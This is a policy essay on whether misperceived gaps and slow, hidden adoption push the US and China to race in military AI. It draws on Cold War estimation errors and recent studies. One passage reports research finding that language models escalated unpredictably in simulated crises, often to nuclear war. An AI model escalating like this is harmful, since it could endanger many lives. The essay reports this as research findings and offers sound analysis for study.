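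The case for urgency can be made without claiming a gap. In *Red Lines*, CNAS researchers examine the systems of seven leading Chinese AI developers and recommend judging them by what they can do, not only by how far they trail. They report that these systems can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. The Stanford speaker similarly argued that if both sides keep improving, a country that stays six to nine months behind will still reach dangerous levels of capability.

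That argument is sound, and a critic of threat inflation can accept it. A hospital or power company has to defend itself against a capable Chinese model whether or not an American model is better. But the argument supports stronger defences more directly than it supports fielding American military AI with less testing. The case for less testing depends on the belief that delay would let China overtake American forces, and there is much less evidence about Chinese forces than about Chinese models.

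Weak evidence of a gap can justify some haste, as it did for planners in the 1950s who prepared for the worst case. But it justifies less when rushing is itself dangerous. A targeting system rushed into use may be unreliable, and could kill the wrong people or start a fight neither side wanted.

### What would tie a decision to a false belief?

To show that a misperception caused a decision, a historian would need to know what the decision-makers believed about the rival and what evidence available at the time contradicted those beliefs. The historian would also need some sign that they would otherwise have decided differently. Charles Wilson's 1957 cut in the B-52 production goal is a fairly good example because he publicly cited the overestimate of Soviet production, although he had other reasons too.

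Officials may privately hold exaggerated beliefs about China, but no public evidence shows that such beliefs produced an American decision on military AI. In his memorandum, Hegseth asserts that the United States leads, and most of his reasons for haste would still apply if China were years behind. The 2027 drone request follows a war in which drones have been important to both sides.

In 2017 Sam Altman, a founder of OpenAI, warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". This is evidence that a vendor tried to exploit a perceived gap, but not that the perceived gap led to a decision.

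The Chinese articles that CSET studied come closer because they base a recommendation on a belief that public evidence contradicted. A Chinese budget or order that repeated the mistaken figures would connect that belief to a military decision. On the American side, the most useful records would be an intelligence estimate of what Chinese units could do in January 2026, with any dissents, and drafts of Hegseth's strategy from before and after his staff read the estimate.

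## Does slow, hidden adoption make racing on perceptions more likely?

Suppose two identical armies each announce ten AI projects a year, and half the projects work but take five years to reach trained units. After six years, each army has announced 60 projects and fielded five. If each knows its own results exactly but sees only its rival's announcements, each will compare its own five systems with its rival's 60 announced projects and conclude that it is far behind. If projects took one year instead of five, each army would have fielded 25, and its rival would appear to have 2.4 times as many systems rather than 12 times as many.

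The numbers are invented, but they show how slow and hidden adoption could lead states to race on mistaken beliefs. The full argument is:

1. Armed forces adopt AI slowly.
2. Outsiders see announcements and new models sooner than they see fielded systems.
3. Each military knows its own obstacles in detail and its rival's hardly at all.
4. Each therefore tends to believe that it is behind, or soon will be.
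5. A military that believes this hurries.

There is good evidence that adoption is slow and that outsiders see announcements first. But claims about what militaries know of each other's obstacles, and what they conclude and do as a result, are mostly inferences.

### The evidence for each step

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) sorts the obstacles to American adoption into eight groups, including technical faults, military culture, factories, testing and training. The Navy ordered the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012. It first flew a year later but was not cleared for operations until 2019. In 2024, while the Navy was fighting the Houthis in Yemen, a warship's captain put off installing an AI software update over doubts about using it in combat. Steckler expects slow uptake to be "the norm" unless a catastrophic threat is imminent.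 His main example is autonomous drones, which he considers among the hardest kinds of AI to adopt, so software for headquarters may spread faster.

Reorganisations can add to the delay. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* warns that moving the Pentagon's AI office into its research office will push AI projects back into the ordinary budget process. The Chinese military also seems slow. A 2021 Chinese article cited in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* describes the military's pace in AI as "relatively lagging behind".

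The same study gives the best evidence that announcements affect rivals before any weapon appears. In late 2014, Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel announced the Third Offset, a strategy that Chinese analysts read as a plan to keep the American military lead by using AI. In early 2016, AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, beat one of the world's best players. Chinese defence writers had shown little interest in military AI before 2015, but their output on it then grew rapidly. Of the 140 articles in the study, the most cited is about how AlphaGo worked and its possible military uses. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University, who co-wrote it, warned in another article that "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up". Hu and his colleagues were reacting to a strategy and a board-game program, not to a fielded capability. Other things also drew attention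 to AI in those years, so the timing alone doesn't prove that American news caused the surge.

The research on each side suggests that militaries know their own obstacles much better than their rivals', but this is an inference. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, learned of the captain's decision from a defence official. Bresnick studied Chinese obstacles through journal articles, and says it is unclear how far the perceptions in them match reality. He still learned a good deal, so it would be too strong to say that militaries know hardly anything about their rivals' obstacles.

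The best evidence that both sides can think they are behind comes from the early 2020s. In October 2021, the Pentagon's former software chief said in an interview that the United States had already lost the AI fight to China. The Atlantic Council's *Eye to Eye in AI* cites the interview but rejects such fatalism. At about the same time, many of the Chinese experts Bresnick studied worried that China trailed. Bresnick told Lawfare that people he met in American government and industry believed China was catching up or pulling ahead in military AI. When he asked why, their answers never quite satisfied him. But worried people are more likely to speak up, and Hegseth claims an American lead in his January 2026 strategy.

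The link from belief to haste is the weakest. Chinese writers who think China is behind do urge faster work, but Hegseth ordered haste while saying the United States was ahead. A government that fears a rival's progress can also try to slow the rival down. *The US Factor* says American talk of losing the AI race helped motivate the Biden administration's restrictions on chip sales to China. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), several analysts responded to DeepSeek's success by calling for measures such as export controls rather than faster American development.

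### Four objections

If a rival adopts AI slowly, analysts have years to discover that they overestimated it, but the extra time helps only if they get new evidence. American analysts did get it in the case of Soviet bombers, because they could see that the factories were not speeding up. An outsider who cannot see what units do may base the fifth year's estimate on the same kind of announcement as the first. The correction also has to come before the government commits itself. American agencies abandoned their belief in a missile gap in September 1961, but McNamara's plan for 1,000 Minuteman missiles stayed in place. Hegseth's 30-day deadline for deploying new models leaves very little time to check what a rival has fielded.

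Analysts can also correct an estimate without seeing the rival's units, by assuming that the rival faces obstacles like their own. In the opening example, an army that had fielded one system for every 12 projects it announced could apply that ratio to its rival's 60 announcements and get the right answer. Thomas Lanphier reasoned similarly in 1958 when he argued that six Soviet tests were too few for the official missile forecast.

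This is a strong objection, and the published evidence on China supports it. Besides the obstacles both militaries face, Bresnick found that Chinese experts were worried about their military's data, advanced sensors, technical standards and testing. CEPA's *China Bets Big on Military AI* adds dependence on foreign chips, a possible shortage of skilled staff, and centralised decision-making that may keep commanders from using AI well. It also says nobody can know which country is ahead.

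However, a rival's obstacles may be different. Chinese companies have over 80 percent of the global drone market, while American ones struggle to build drones in large numbers. An analyst who assumed that China would have the same trouble would be mirror-imaging, as in the forecasts of Soviet bombers, and would underestimate China. Leaders also have to ask for the correction and believe it, and the answers Bresnick got suggest that many people who worry about China have not tried to make one. Governments may therefore make the error even though they can avoid it.

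Slow adoption, like the captain's delay of the software update, might at least limit the damage from a false alarm. A frightened government may sign contracts and make speeches, but few dangerous weapons will reach its units. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly says that the risks of hype can be low if a disappointing technology is never fielded.

But a government in a hurry can cut testing more easily than it can train experienced operators or build a domestic battery industry. In May 2025, the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 percent and the budget by 80 percent. Steckler doesn't attribute these cuts to fear of China, but they show how quickly a safeguard can be removed. Haste may therefore leave most of the delay in place while making the systems that arrive less reliable. During the Second World War, the United States rushed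 the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and it lost more of them to engine problems than to enemy fire.

A false alarm can also spread even if neither side fields anything. If one army in the opening example doubled its announcements out of fear but fielded nothing extra, its rival would see a larger threat.

Hidden progress can also make a rival less worried, and this objection has no complete answer. An army that concealed its working systems while its officers published complaints would look weaker than it was. Secrecy can also make both sides overconfident. Rendall and colleagues warn that because AI is hard to count, rivals may judge the balance of power differently and go to war, each expecting to do well.

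Hidden adoption makes large errors about a rival's capabilities more likely, but it doesn't determine whether observers overestimate or underestimate them. That depends partly on what the rival publishes. Governments and companies probably announce new projects more often than they announce failures, so observers who rely on publicity will tend to overestimate a rival. In the survey of NATO officials, people tended to think that whatever statement they were given was true, which suggests the same bias.

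### Slowness and secrecy are separate problems

The table sorts cases by how quickly a capability reached units and how well outsiders could see it there.

| | Visible | Hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Slow** | Soviet heavy bombers after the U-2 flights of July 1956 | Soviet heavy bombers before those flights; the first Soviet ICBMs, until 1961; most military AI today |
| **Fast** | The Soviet ICBM buildup of the late 1960s; drones in Ukraine | Military AI, if its main obstacles fell |

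The bombers are the most useful case because they became easier to see while production stayed slow, and American forecasts fell. The ICBM estimates also fell sharply once Corona satellites had photographed enough of the Soviet Union, although the Soviets were still deploying slowly. Slow deployment left a long interval between the first tests and the first units, and secrecy let Americans overestimate how many missiles the Soviets had during that time.

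Analysts who can see what a rival has now may still misjudge what it will decide to build. American satellites could photograph Soviet launch sites in the late 1960s, but US intelligence agencies had forecast far too few for 1970.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger in developing human-level AI lies in the long, ambiguous period before it arrives, when states may misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. She concludes that faster progress could be safer. But she assumes that governments can observe test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. In effect, she compares a slow, hidden race with a fast, visible one, and most of the benefit may come from the visibility. In the same collection, Miles Brundage objects that fierce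 competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Neither focuses mainly on how armed forces adopt AI, but the distinction between speed and visibility applies there too.

War can speed up the development of military AI and make it easier to see. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, write that the war in Ukraine has cut development cycles from years to months. As drones proved effective there, other militaries shifted spending to autonomous systems and defences against drones. They were responding to a real capability, so this spending is poor evidence of racing on false beliefs. The software is still harder to see than the drones. For example, Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, but that figure comes from a Ukrainian official.

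### How quickly software could spread

A Soviet missile site took months to build, so an analyst who knew how many were under construction could set an upper limit on the estimate for the following year. Military software has no such limit, because once a model works on a secure network, a force can give it to many headquarters at almost no extra cost.

Militaries have already adopted some software quickly. Project Maven went from training algorithms to using them live in under a year, according to Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline*. An American official told a journalist that computer vision, which recognises objects in images, raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Claude raised it to 5,000. Ukraine used to spend one to two years testing and approving an unmanned system, and now sometimes does it in two weeks.

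Adoption can also speed up suddenly because a project has to get past every obstacle before a unit can use it. Suppose a typical project has an 80 percent chance of passing each of Steckler's eight kinds of obstacle. If the chances are independent, about 17 percent of projects reach units. If each chance rises to 95 percent, about 66 percent do. This modest improvement at each obstacle roughly quadruples the number of fielded systems, with little warning for an outsider who counted only those systems. The obstacles overlap, so the actual jump could be smaller or larger.

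Finding few Chinese units using AI today is therefore weak evidence that few will use it next year. But the claim that software could spread quickly is about what a rival could do, as was the forecast of 500 Soviet ICBMs. Before treating it as a prediction, an analyst should look for signs that the rival has removed particular obstacles, such as new training courses, changes in doctrine, or exercises in which ordinary units use the software.

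Some obstacles to adoption would remain even in a major war. Steckler expects political resistance to collapse first and paperwork to shrink with it, while training and manufacturing would take much longer. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 even though it had more autonomous technology than before. A decision aid for headquarters needs fewer people and no new factory, so it could spread much faster than a fleet of autonomous drones.

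### Better information

The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) recommends that the Pentagon introduce AI in stages and build its own team to test vendors' claims. It says some companies have marketed language models as able to replace intelligence analysts immediately. The article offers no evidence that such a team would change decisions, but testing has exposed problems in older weapons. THAAD, an American missile defence system, failed tests for years after 1995, and its manufacturer blamed rushed development and poor quality control. The first system did not enter service until 2008.

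Results also depend on the test's setup. Several studies found that off-the-shelf language models escalate unpredictably in simulated crises, often to nuclear war. The article describes a counter-study in which simple instructions such as "be cautious" greatly reduced the escalation. A government learns mainly about its own systems from testing. Testing could indirectly correct its beliefs about a rival, since a government that has watched its own software fail in smoke or dust has reason to doubt a rival's boasts about similar software.

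Intelligence estimates could report separately what a rival's companies have built, what its forces have bought and what trained units can use, and then forecast what those units will probably be able to do by a given date. The Pentagon finding, reported by DefenseScoop, that China has been catching up in generative AI concerns only the technology. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests using Chinese civilian decision-making software as a proxy for the military's likely progress. That would help an analyst judge what Chinese forces could soon have, but would be little help in judging what they have now.

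Careful categories such as "probable" can't make up for missing evidence. The American agencies' first "probable" forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers, in February 1960, was still at least 35 times too high for mid-1961. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends devoting significant intelligence resources to finding out the true state of Chinese AI, partly because Western observers have overestimated it before. It concerns the race to human-level AI, and an agency that followed its recommendation would need different sources to learn what military units can do.

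Researchers can also track adoption publicly. CSET has studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024, along with 9,000 requests for bids from the same years. Neither set shows what military units received, and a headline that cited only the requests could add to the alarm that tracking is meant to correct.

A government could publish figures on its adoption, including delays and cancelled projects. They might reassure a rival, but they would also reveal weaknesses, and the rival might not believe them. Kreps notes that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it discloses its progress while its rival stays secretive.

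Exchanges between militaries would let each side ask the other directly about its adoption of AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation, from treaties that limit weapons. Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Probasco and colleagues recommend talks with China about AI that helps commanders make decisions. They think the talks are unlikely to produce binding commitments but could still help establish minimum technical standards.

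Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement under which the American and Soviet navies shared information to avoid clashes at sea. He thinks the naval agreement only slightly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. An agreement on autonomous systems would be harder to check, because an observer cannot see how much autonomy a system has. Disclosure might help a rival improve its own systems, and in some of the formal models disclosure leads closely matched rivals to take more risks. Sharing information under such an agreement is more likely to stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack than to show it how many of the other side's units can use AI.
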